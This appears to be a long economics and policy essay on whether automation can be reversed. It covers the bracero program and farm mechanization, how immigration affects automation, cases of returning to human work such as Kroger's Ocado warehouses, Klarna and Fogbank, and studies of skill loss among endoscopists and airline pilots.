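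Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether ending the bracero program raised farm wages. They collected bracero counts for each state from government archives and compared states before and after the program ended. They measured a state's exposure by the share of Mexicans among its seasonal farm workers in 1955. The share was above 20 percent in six states, including California and Texas, and zero in about half of the 46 states in the comparison. If losing braceros raised wages, wages should have grown faster after 1964 in the more exposed states.

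They first calculated that, in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the seasonal workforce, losing them should have raised farm wages by about 12 percent if farmers could not change their methods. If farmers could buy more equipment but had to keep the same technology and crops, the increase should have been about 3 percent. The actual estimate for such a state is a fall of about 2.5 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough to reject both predicted increases.

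Clemens and colleagues did not find a detectable gain in American employment either, but this result is much less precise. For the same state, their main estimate in percentage terms is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter. Replacing every bracero with an American would have required a rise of 43 percent, so the estimate rules out full replacement but not a modest gain. The government had been trying to recruit Americans for years, but a longer version of the paper quotes researchers at the Department of Agriculture, who wrote two years after the program ended that neither growers nor the employment service had managed to recruit a workforce for the braceros' old jobs.

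Undocumented workers do not seem to explain the missing wage gain. According to Mexican records, more than 99 percent of the braceros who left for the United States in 1963 and 1964 returned. Border arrests barely rose in the years just after the program ended, although the Border Patrol had slightly more staff than before.

Farmers still needed braceros when Congress ended the program. Members of Congress from the states that used them most still supported it, while support collapsed among members from other states. This makes it more likely that the labor shortage led to mechanization than the reverse.

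### How farmers adjusted

Wages can stay the same after nearly a third of the workforce leaves if farmers have two methods to choose from. Suppose a district has ten plots of land, and each takes four workers to farm by hand or one with a machine. With 31 workers, farmers can work seven plots by hand and three by machine. If nine workers leave, the remaining 22 can still farm all ten plots, four by hand and six by machine. Each plot still has as many workers as its method needs, so an additional worker is worth as much as before and the wage does not change. This mechanism is the core of the model that Clemens and colleagues use, and it applies as long as farmers find both methods worth using.

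The tomato harvest employed more braceros than any other single activity. A harvesting machine had been on the market since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much a worker could harvest, but few growers had bought it. As soon as the bracero program ended, Californian growers switched to the machine very quickly. Adoption did not jump comparably in Ohio, which had employed almost no braceros. This comparison is only suggestive, because yearly figures on tomato mechanization seem to exist only for these two states, but it agrees with the accounts of people who studied the industry at the time.

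The shortage made tomato growers adopt a harvester that engineers had already built. A shortage can bring about this kind of automation in only a few years, whereas inventing a machine usually takes much longer. The harvester was too rough for delicate tomatoes sold fresh, which made up about a fifth of production.

Cotton is a weaker example. Machines picked 8 percent of the main type of American cotton in 1950 and 78 percent by 1964, so the end of the program could only speed up a change that was nearly complete. Mechanical picking had been technically possible since the 1920s, but it became practical only after breeders developed taller plants whose bolls opened at the same time, chemists supplied better weed killers, and ginners adapted their equipment to dirtier cotton. Farmers and their suppliers had rebuilt the industry around a machine, but probably none of these changes would have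 stopped a person from picking the cotton by hand.

Sugar beet farmers already harvested by machine, but many still relied on people for thinning and weeding. Shortly before the bracero program ended, the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists called for an all-out effort to mechanize this work, explicitly because the braceros were leaving. This is fairly direct evidence that a shortage changed what engineers worked on. The statistics add little because they include only one year after the program.

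For most other crops that depended on braceros, no comparable machine existed. Production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell substantially in the affected states relative to other states, and stayed lower. Lettuce growers changed how they cut and packed the crop, but this apparently did not make up for the missing workers. The labor shortage increased mechanization only where a suitable machine was for sale. Countries short of care workers may face the same problem as the lettuce growers for some time, because AI-controlled robots can do little with their fingers in 2026.

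In the model, if the nine workers in the example came back, farmers would return three plots to hand work and the wage would again stay the same. This assumes that growers can switch methods without paying a re-entry cost. The government did not bring the braceros back, so there is no evidence of what Californian tomato growers would have done if it had. The case is much better evidence for induced automation than for or against lock-in.

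### What happens when workers arrive

If scarce labor encourages employers to automate, plentiful labor should discourage them. Researchers can test this by studying immigration, although the arriving workers are usually newcomers rather than the people who left.

In the 1980s and 1990s, some American metropolitan areas gained many more low-skilled workers than others because immigrants tend to settle where earlier immigrants live. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) found that equipment and metal-products plants in the areas that gained more of these workers adopted significantly less automation machinery per unit of output. The machinery replaced the least-skilled workers but made workers with intermediate skills more useful.

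Machinery per unit of output can fall without any plant removing a machine. If a plant with ten machines hires more people and raises production from 100 to 125 units a day, it goes from one machine for every 10 units to one for every 12.5, with all ten machines still running. Lewis's result shows that a larger supply of workers slowed automation relative to production, but the result would be the same whether plants bought fewer new machines or got rid of old ones.

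In Germany, the arrival of workers affected invention. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, about 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to West Germany, many of them willing to take low-skilled manual jobs. In 1996 and 1997, most West German states began assigning them to particular regions, which limited their freedom to move to where jobs were plentiful. *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) used this policy to compare trends in automation patents across regions.

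Danzer and colleagues found that an increase in low-skilled immigrant workers led to fewer patents for automation technology. The effect was strongest among large manufacturing firms and mostly concerned inventions for production processes. An earlier version of their paper, listed by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition, estimated the reduction at 0.05 patents for each additional worker per 1,000 manual and unskilled workers. The effect peaked two years after the immigrants arrived and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled employees.

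This is good evidence that the supply of labor influences invention in both directions, as Acemoglu's theory implies. But a region that files fewer new patents still has its old ones, and firms could keep using the robots they already had.

Both studies therefore concern new machines and new ideas, and neither shows people taking over work that machines were already doing. Re-entry would probably begin with slower adoption. If employers bought fewer new machines for ten or twenty years, wear would reduce the number in use, and people would gradually return to the work. The American and German results make this first step plausible, at least in industries that still employ many manual workers. They are much less informative about an industry that has closed its training courses and has no experienced workers left, because new arrivals in the factories studied could learn from colleagues.

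An influx of workers can also increase investment in machinery. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, studied American manufacturing between 1860 and 1930, using immigration to measure how counties responded to changes in their mix of skills. Until about 1890, machinery and other capital increased the usefulness of low-skilled workers even more than that of high-skilled workers, so the arrival of low-skilled workers could attract investment. Around 1890, the relationship shifted in favor of high-skilled workers. Whether a labor shortage leads to automation therefore depends on the machines of the time. For example, robots that need a person beside them to fix their mistakes may spread more slowly when workers are scarce.

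In *Immigration and Production Technology*, a review of the field, Lewis (2012) calculated that the estimated effect of immigration on the relative wages of low-skilled workers shrinks by 40 percent when one accounts, to a realistic degree, for capital working better with skilled labor. Wages thus fall less than simple models predict when immigrants arrive, just as they rose less than expected when the braceros left, probably because employers adjust their methods in both cases. Adjustment in both directions makes a one-way switch to machines seem less likely in general, though one could still occur in particular trades.

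### The politics of the mechanized South

The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that southern landowners long used their power to block a federal welfare state, until mechanization ended their desire for a pool of cheap labor. Grove and Heinicke summarize this argument in their account of the cotton harvest.

The 1927 flood shows why planters might have feared federal benefits. They withheld Red Cross food from Black people who refused assigned work, and argued that free rations would "spoil" their workers. A family with a reliable income from the federal government would have depended much less on a planter's goodwill. Once machines did the work, that independence no longer threatened the harvest. On this account, mechanization helped remove an obstacle to benefits for poor people nationwide.

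In *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore*, the historian Greta de Jong argues that southern welfare and development policies encouraged Black people to leave the region once plantations no longer needed their labor. This allowed wealthy white families to avoid responsibility for the workers whose labor had made them rich. Employers also retaliated economically against civil rights activists. By the mid-1960s these policies had forced hundreds of thousands of people to leave, while unemployment and poverty rose among those who stayed.

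The two accounts suggest opposite effects, but both could be true. A landowner who no longer needs workers has less reason to oppose a federal program that would make them independent, and less reason to care whether they can make a living nearby. The same change could therefore help poor people nationally while harming them locally.

Before mechanization, planters' need for Black workers gave those workers little power. That need motivated the vagrancy laws and the forced work in the camps. It also gave workers some protection, since planters competed for tenants partly through their reputation for violence or restraint, and some resisted the Ku Klux Klan to keep their workforce. Mechanization weakened planters' motives both to coerce workers and to protect them. De Jong's account offers some support for the view that humans will lose influence when institutions stop needing their labor,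 but people who hold that view also have to explain why workers were so oppressed while planters still depended on them.

De Jong adds that white elites wanted fewer Black residents partly because they feared Black political power. If so, the workers still had political influence after their labor had lost its value, and reducing that influence took deliberate policy. A group may therefore keep or gain political rights even as its labor loses economic value.

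Neither argument has the kind of comparison that makes the flood research persuasive. The South changed in many other ways during the same decades, including through the civil rights movement, and a region with legal segregation is an imperfect guide to an aging democracy whose displaced workers can vote. Public opinion could also restrain employers in the South. The Delta and Pine Land Company tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War, because the public disapproved of the unemployment they would cause.

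The federal government heavily subsidized and coordinated the mechanization of cotton. Proposals to pay for retraining or relocating the farm workers who lost their jobs never became law.

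## Case reports of facilities built for machines and of returns to human work

The American farmers who mechanized never got their old workers back, but a few companies and governments have since returned to human work or tried to. Some of them depended on buildings where people could not have done the work, and a return looks hardest in buildings of that kind.

### A freight road without drivers

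Japan's transport ministry wants to move goods between Tokyo and Osaka on an "autoflow road", a separate road where unmanned electric vehicles would run day and night. According to The Japan Times (2025), the ministry plans to build it on expressway medians or under the expressways, and to open some sections in the mid-2030s.

The main justification is a shortage of drivers. The number of road haulage drivers fell from 980,000 in 1995 to 767,000 in 2015, and the ministry's draft final summary of July 2025 includes a forecast of 519,000 for 2030 without intervention. Japan has also limited drivers' overtime since 2024. Without countermeasures, the country could lack 34 percent of the transport capacity it needs in fiscal 2030, or enough to carry 940 million tons of goods.

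If the unmanned vehicles later stopped being the better choice, drivers would have trouble taking over inside the corridor, partly because their trucks might not fit. The unmanned vehicles would carry standard pallets of 1.1 by 1.1 meters, loaded at most 2.2 meters high. The ministry's report on trials in the winter of 2025–26 put the width needed for three lanes at 4 to 5.8 meters. A large Japanese truck is about 2.5 meters wide and can be 3.8 meters high, so it would fit between the walls, but probably not under the roof of a tunnel built for such low loads. The planners also want to keep people out as far as possible and to automate maintenance so that repairs do not stop the traffic.

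People could not match the planned driving either, though their slow reactions would be a smaller obstacle than the tunnel's low roof. The ministry's highest capacity estimate assumes a speed of 80 km/h with 10 meters from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. A vehicle would cover that distance in less than half a second, while a human driver needs about a second just to react. But each unmanned vehicle would carry only one ton, and one person can drive a truck that carries ten. If the tunnel were high enough for such trucks, a single lane of them, full and two seconds apart, would move about 60 percent as much as three lanes of the small vehicles.

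The lack of manual controls is another problem. The companies in the trials used autonomous carts, a self-driving vehicle and a carriage that a linear motor moves along a track. A pallet cart has no seat or steering wheel, so nobody can drive it when the software fails. In one trial, the detection system detected every simulated fire but only 67 percent of the 12-kilogram objects that fell on the road, and none of the 4-kilogram ones. The ministry has not yet tested how people would step in during an emergency. If they have to step in often, the engineers will need to build in a way for them to do so, which would also make a later return to human work easier.

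Finally, the rules can keep people out. A regulator might license a tunnel for unattended operation on the assumption that nobody is inside, and the builder could then leave out the exits, ventilation and lighting that drivers need. People could return only after a refit and a new license. Japan has not written such rules yet. *The Vision of Autoflow Road*, an English overview from the transport ministry (MLIT), lists the regulatory framework, structural standards and safety criteria as matters still to be discussed. Requiring access for people now would probably cost far less than adding it after construction.

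Even if people could never drive in the corridor, they could still carry its freight by truck on the expressway next to it, which would stay open. The ministry expects the corridor to carry 78 to 210 million tons a year, or 8 to 22 percent of the predicted shortfall. Japanese trucks carried 2.51 billion tons in fiscal 2023, so most truck driving would continue. A shortage of drivers for the long routes is the more likely bottleneck. One speaker in the minutes of the ministry's expert panel mentioned a prediction that the number of long-distance drivers will fall sooner than the number of local delivery drivers.

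A tunnel could still prolong the use of machines far more than a robot can, because it lasts many decades rather than perhaps ten years. During that time, its operator only has to compare running costs with what truckers charge. Gazzetta's *Η Ιαπωνία θάβει «μεταφορικό ιμάντα» μήκους 500 χλμ. μεταξύ Τόκιο-Οσάκα* mentions estimates of up to ¥3.7 trillion for the whole link, mostly for tunnels, without naming their source. If the figure is even roughly right, a very large sum would be sunk before the link carried any freight.

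The size of that sum may also prevent the project. The ministry is counting on private money, but companies it consulted feared that banks would not lend for an unprecedented project and that demand would fluctuate. A comment in the panel's minutes warned that the planned capacity could be too large, because the Tokyo–Osaka route accounts for only about 10 percent of national freight.

So far the corridor consists of plans and small trials. Using the best trial figures, the ministry calculated that moving one truckload of 16 pallets over 10 kilometers would take an hour and 48 minutes, including 48 minutes for loading and unloading. At the 10 km/h assumed in this calculation, three lanes would cover less than 3 percent of the shortfall. According to a ministry progress report of March 2026, the project's consortium has 127 companies. The consortium's infrastructure group still has to work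 out how to connect the corridor to freight hubs and maintain it efficiently. The government's economic policy of June 2025 sets fiscal 2027 as the deadline for a trial on an unfinished stretch of expressway.

### Kroger's automated warehouses

The grocery warehouses that the British company Ocado designs for supermarket chains are already in service, and people could hardly run one by hand. Goods sit in plastic bins stacked in deep columns, with no aisles for people to walk through. Robots on wheels drive across a steel grid on top of the stacks at up to four meters a second, lift bins out and take them to stations where people or robot arms pack the orders. To reach a bin at the bottom, the robots must first move every bin above it. A central computer directs all the robots, which have no driver's controls. If the system failed for good, the practical solution would be to clear the hall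 and put in shelves.

Licensing is not much of an obstacle here, since people already work beside the grid. The warehouses employ many people. When Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, decided to close three of the warehouses, USA Today reported that more than 1,000 people would lose their jobs, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*.

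Kroger partnered with Ocado in 2018 and originally committed to 20 sites. Grocery Dive reports that Kroger paused the project in September 2023 to see whether the existing sites would meet their targets. It nevertheless announced new Ocado technology in 2024, and it still planned to expand less than a year before the closures. In September 2025 interim chief executive Ron Sargent announced a review of every site. Two months later Kroger said it would close the centers in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Mistry's *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge* gives January 2026 as the closing date.

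The robots do not seem to have been the main problem. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that the centers were outside cities, where too few people ordered and vans had to drive too far. American customers also cared more about fast delivery than Kroger had expected. The company therefore shifted online orders toward its more than 2,700 stores, which are closer to customers.

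Most of the $2.6 billion charge is an impairment, which records that assets are worth less than the company's books say. It is not a re-entry cost, because Kroger had spent the money years earlier and could not get it back by keeping the centers open. According to Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*, the total also includes a one-time payment of $350 million to Ocado. That payment is a fee for leaving a partnership, but it discourages a return to human work just as a re-entry cost would.

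Kroger expects the closures and other changes to its online business to raise profits by about $400 million in 2026. If that is right, the gain will cover the payment to Ocado within a year. The cost of returning to human work itself was probably small, because Kroger's stores already had shelves, staff and customers. Sargent said they could expand rapid delivery "without significant capital investments".

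Sargent told investors that Kroger had put too little money into growing its stores because so much had gone into fulfillment centers and other areas. This weakly supports the idea that rebuilding around machines makes it harder to return to human work, since stores that have gone without investment are harder to rely on again. In this case the delay was short, and Kroger planned to build 30 percent more new stores in 2026.

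Five of Kroger's automated centers were to stay open. Chain Store Age reports that the company will keep using automated fulfillment where demand is dense and will test smaller automated systems inside stores. Kroger moved the work from the three buildings to places where people could do it, rather than having people take over the buildings. Japanese shippers could also move their work this way if the freight corridor failed.

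Empire, which owns the Sobeys supermarkets in Canada, made a similar reversal in January 2026, when it said it would close its Ocado center in Calgary because online grocery shopping in Alberta had grown less than expected. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports a charge of about 750 million dollars, presumably Canadian, for Empire's change of strategy, and expected compensation of about £18 million for Ocado. In City AM's *Ocado shares tumble as boss warns of job cuts*, Ocado's chief executive says the end of most exclusivity deals leaves the company free to look for new partners.

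In South Korea, by contrast, Lotte Shopping has said it will invest ₩950 billion in six Ocado centers by 2030, and it planned to open the first, in Busan, in the first half of 2026. According to ZDNet Korea, these warehouses make money only when they run close to full capacity, and they work best in densely populated cities. Busan is much more densely populated than Alberta, and South Korea is running short of workers. Both differences make Lotte less likely to want to return to human work, so the North American closures are a poor guide to what will happen in South Korea.

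### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known company to have replaced people with AI and then reversed the decision. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI's technology, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The average conversation took two minutes instead of eleven, and customers came back with the same problem 25 percent less often. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

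Fifteen months later Klarna was hiring people for customer service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that he wanted customers to know they could always reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* describes an "Uber-type" model, in which people work remotely when Klarna needs them, and adds that Klarna still expected its workforce to shrink as people left.

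People probably took little work back from the chatbot. CX Dive reported after the announcement that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of all inquiries, the same share as in its first month. The new jobs were partly meant to replace the thousands of agents Klarna employed through outside contractors, so the recruits would mainly take over from other people. The chatbot's workload may have grown. Klarna said in 2024 that the chatbot did the work of 700 agents, and Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a market research page and not a very strong source, gives a figure of more than 850 by early 2026.

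Klarna could change course quickly because it had never stopped using human agents, and its contractors could still explain how to calm an angry customer. The press reports give no cost for the pilot, but hiring students to log in from home requires no new building and little training. The case shows that a company can overestimate how much human work it can do without, but it shows very little about returning to human work after the workers have gone.

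### Norsk Hydro's return to paper

On 19 March 2019, attackers encrypted computers across the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro, which employed about 35,000 people in 40 countries. The company shut down its network to stop the damage from spreading, refused to pay a ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. In the meantime, it had to make aluminum with much less help from computers.

The smelters kept running with more manual work. The plants that press aluminum into profiles for doors, cars and window frames suffered most, because they depended on computers to know what each customer had ordered and how to set the machines. Workers used printed order lists and old binders, and at some plants retired colleagues came back to help. After about a week, most of this division was producing at 70 to 80 percent of normal, but the part that makes building systems was almost at a standstill.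 The company estimated the financial damage in the first half of 2019 at around 600 million kroner (roughly $70 million).

This was an emergency and nobody wanted it to last, so it is weak evidence about whether people could compete with automated production in normal times. The furnaces and presses also still worked, so people took over planning, record-keeping and some control of the machines but did not have to shape metal by hand. Within those limits, the case is encouraging, because a highly computerized manufacturer got most of its output back within days using its own staff and whatever it still had on paper.

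The retired workers could help because the plants had computerized their work within a single career. Twenty years later, fewer of them would have been alive, and the survivors would have remembered less. Printed instructions last longer, but they are useful only while they describe the machines actually in the plant.

### Fogbank and the loss of know-how

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in 1989, and later closed and demolished the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The know-how was lost without any automation, but the case is still relevant because it shows what it might take to resume a job after everyone who knew how to do it has left.

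Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and found that it needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left. The agency had to build a new plant, and when engineers there followed what they knew of the old method, the product did not meet requirements. The agency also spent $23 million on an alternative material. It spent another $69 million to solve the production problems, which lasted until 2008, and the first refurbished warhead was about a year late.

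Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that modern cleaning methods had caused the trouble by removing an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records and a full team of retired experts might not have solved the problem at once. A process that runs without interruption can depend on things that nobody has noticed, and these can disappear during a pause.

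Some of the eight years went to problems that had little to do with lost knowledge. The agency had to design and build a plant for a toxic and flammable solvent under the safety and secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. A bakery returning to kneading dough by hand would have none of these problems. The engineers also eventually succeeded, so for a rich government with a strong reason to go back, even the nearly complete loss of a skill was reversible within a decade, though expensive to undo.

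### The US Navy's return to the stars

Before satellite navigation, a ship's officer could find the ship's position by measuring how high the sun or certain stars were above the horizon. The method requires a sextant, an accurate clock, a set of tables and some practice. As GPS became reliable, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s. The Navy later worried that an enemy could jam GPS signals or attack the computers that use them, so it brought the subject back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy began teaching it again in 2015.

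Unlike Fogbank, this case concerns a skill that a machine had made unnecessary. Almost everything needed to restore it still existed. Publishers still printed the tables, textbooks explained each step, and the academy that trains officers for American merchant ships had never stopped teaching the subject. Restoring the skill probably took mostly teachers' time and hours in a crowded timetable.

The Navy brought back the lessons, but it is less certain that it restored the skill. The academy's new course began with about three hours of instruction, enough to explain the principle but hardly enough to make someone reliable on a moving deck at dusk. Controlled studies of individual operators are better suited to measuring how fast such skills fade without practice.

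The Navy also kept GPS, but it wanted some people who could navigate without it. That is a much more modest and cheaper aim than returning the whole job to people. A country that wanted to keep a way back from machine labor could do the same for other trades by paying a small number of people to keep practicing, so that they could teach the rest if needed.

### What made returning easier

The table compares the five main cases by the people and instructions that were left and by the scale of the equipment.

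| Case | People with the skill | Written procedures | Equipment given up or lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroger | At work in over 2,700 stores | In daily use | Three very large automated centers | Closures planned about two months after the announcement |
| Klarna | Thousands of contractors | In daily use | None | New hiring, but chatbot's share unchanged |
| Norsk Hydro | Current staff and some retirees | On paper at some plants | Computers across the company | Most output back within about a week |
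| Fogbank | Nearly all gone | Few | One demolished plant | About eight years |
| Celestial navigation | Some, mainly outside the Navy | Complete | None | Lessons resumed, skill level uncertain |

The difficulty of going back was more closely related to whether people and procedures had survived than to the size of the equipment. Kroger gave up some of the largest grocery robots in the world and moved the work within months, while the weapons agency needed years to restart one small production process. In the four cases where people or good instructions were still available, the return began quickly or the main difficulty was something else. The return was slow and expensive in the one case where both had almost disappeared.

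Five cases cannot establish this, though, and they do not clearly separate the effect of having skilled people from that of having written procedures. Kroger and Klarna had both, while Fogbank had almost neither. Celestial navigation comes closest to showing what procedures can do when most practitioners have gone, but a textbook can cover that skill. No textbook can fully cover welding or caring for someone with dementia, and for such work the people probably matter much more than the manual.

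A simpler explanation may be that the work had never stopped everywhere. Staff in Kroger's stores, Klarna's contractors and the merchant marine's teachers were still doing the job when they were needed. Continued practice keeps people who know the work, along with instructions, suppliers, spare parts and ingredients whose importance nobody has noticed, like the one in Fogbank. On this view, a country should worry less about how many robots it has than about whether the last employer still using people in a trade is about to automate.

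Equipment could still matter more than these cases suggest. Kroger could abandon three buildings because it had thousands of others. A hospital system that had rebuilt all its wards around robots, with corridors too narrow for nurses, would have nowhere to move its patients during a refit. None of the five organizations had to turn a machine-only building back into a human workplace, so they provide no evidence of what that would cost.

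The cases also come from the news, which gives more attention to companies that boast about their robots and then retreat than to the many that automate and carry on. This makes returns to human work look more common than they are. The returns also came early, so experienced workers were easy to find. Klarna's announcements were fifteen months apart, and Kroger changed course about seven years after it first agreed to work with Ocado.

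Kroger and Empire went back because they had too few customers near their warehouses, Klarna because it was worried about its service, Norsk Hydro because it was under attack, and the American government because it wanted its warheads and ships to keep working. None of them went back because workers had become plentiful again, which is the situation the dependence hypothesis is about. The hardest test would be an industry in which machines had done all the work for thirty or forty years before employers wanted people again. If an employer in that industry looked for someone to train new workers, found nobody and bought another robot, news outlets would probably not report it.

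## Trials and field studies of skill loss under automation

The retired workers who helped Norsk Hydro through its cyberattack had learned their jobs before computers took over the planning. A plant that has always been automated has no such workers to call. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in the process industries, where operators monitor continuous production and step in when something goes wrong.

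She argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may have become a beginner again. Operators must also take over when there is a fault, which calls for unusual actions and therefore more skill than normal running, but automation has removed the everyday practice that prepared them for this.

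Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Watching a process is a poor substitute for practice, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

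Her paper is five pages of reasoning with few measurements, and it deals mainly with people who must take over a failing process within seconds or minutes. Employers who planned a return to human work would usually have months to prepare. The argument gives good reason to expect skills to fade, but no basis for estimating how much skill would be lost or how long recovery would take.

### Three effects that look alike

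Suppose a bookkeeper's calculator breaks, and she adds 10 columns of figures an hour instead of her usual 40. If she managed 10 before she owned a calculator, she may have lost no skill, but if she managed 15, she has probably lost some. Her apprentice, who has used a calculator since his first day, manages 5 but would have reached 15 if he had learned by hand. He hasn't lost the skill, because he never had it. The bookkeeper may also be managing only 10 this morning because she keeps reaching for the calculator, and may be back at 15 by the afternoon.

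Deskilling means the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. It does not include removal effects, in which people perform worse only because they have just lost the tool. To detect a loss of skill, researchers must test the same experts without the tool before and after long use. To detect a failure to learn, they must compare learners who had the tool with learners who did not, and test both groups without it. To identify a removal effect, they must know how well people performed before they had the tool, or keep testing them to see whether the drop lasts.

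*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites two fairly pure examples of a removal effect. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's Facebook posts and performance reviews, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without a technical background, who could do data science with it but lost the added ability without it. Because the gains in both cases depended on having the AI, losing access to it left people no worse than before they used it.

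### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The main comparison covers only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of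 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI and 22.4 percent of those without it in the same months, but the higher rate was no improvement on the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems because the doctors in the comparison group had also become used to AI.

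The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The centers that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

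Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They worked some days with AI and some without, so the study cannot separate lost skill from the effect of having AI taken away. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it, which sounds more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability. They also dismiss causes unrelated to AI because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a short period. The same reasoning makes it just as doubtful that a few months of part-time AI use eroded skills the doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years.

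A Norwegian trial came closer to isolating skill loss by taking the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, this final share was about the same as before they had the AI.

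Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI caused neither a loss nor a gain in skill, and suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Their result is better evidence against a large lasting loss than against a small one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 percent. The less experienced doctors kept learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The order of the phases was not randomized, since the AI had to be introduced before it could be removed.

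Longer exposure to AI does not seem to have harmed doctors' skills at one other center. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues analyzed more than 4,700 examinations over three years and found no decline in those done without AI. Doctors who already detected many adenomas improved faster than before. However, developers of the AI system were on the research team, and three years of ordinary experience may have offset some loss of skill. The editorial also wrongly describes the decline in the Polish study as following the AI's withdrawal and as affecting mainly less experienced doctors.

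The evidence for skill loss in medicine is therefore very limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Airline pilots without their flight computers

Research on pilots covers a much longer exposure to automation and includes an early experiment that measured forgetting separately from automation. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and recognizing abnormal situations, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014).

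Airline pilots spend much of their time supervising computers. Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had kept most of their skill at reading instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand. During the arrival, pilots who steered without any computer guidance left the assigned course on only 1 of 48 occasions. Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. In the climb after an abandoned landing, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand but followed the computer's cues, and on only 2 of 32 when they flew without the cues.

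Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in the older method, which uses radio beacons, but none still practiced it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misidentified the point where a pilot who cannot land has to climb away, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they apparently struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

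Casner and colleagues also fed the pilots false airspeed readings. Fifteen of the 16 followed them until a warning signaled that the aircraft was close to stalling, and half of the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

Skill loss could plausibly explain the navigation errors, but nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without it. The errors with false airspeed are even harder to interpret, because a pilot who has rarely practiced for such a failure may never have been good at handling it. The pilots also had only one day in the simulator, so some of their mistakes may have been a removal effect that a week of practice would have eliminated.

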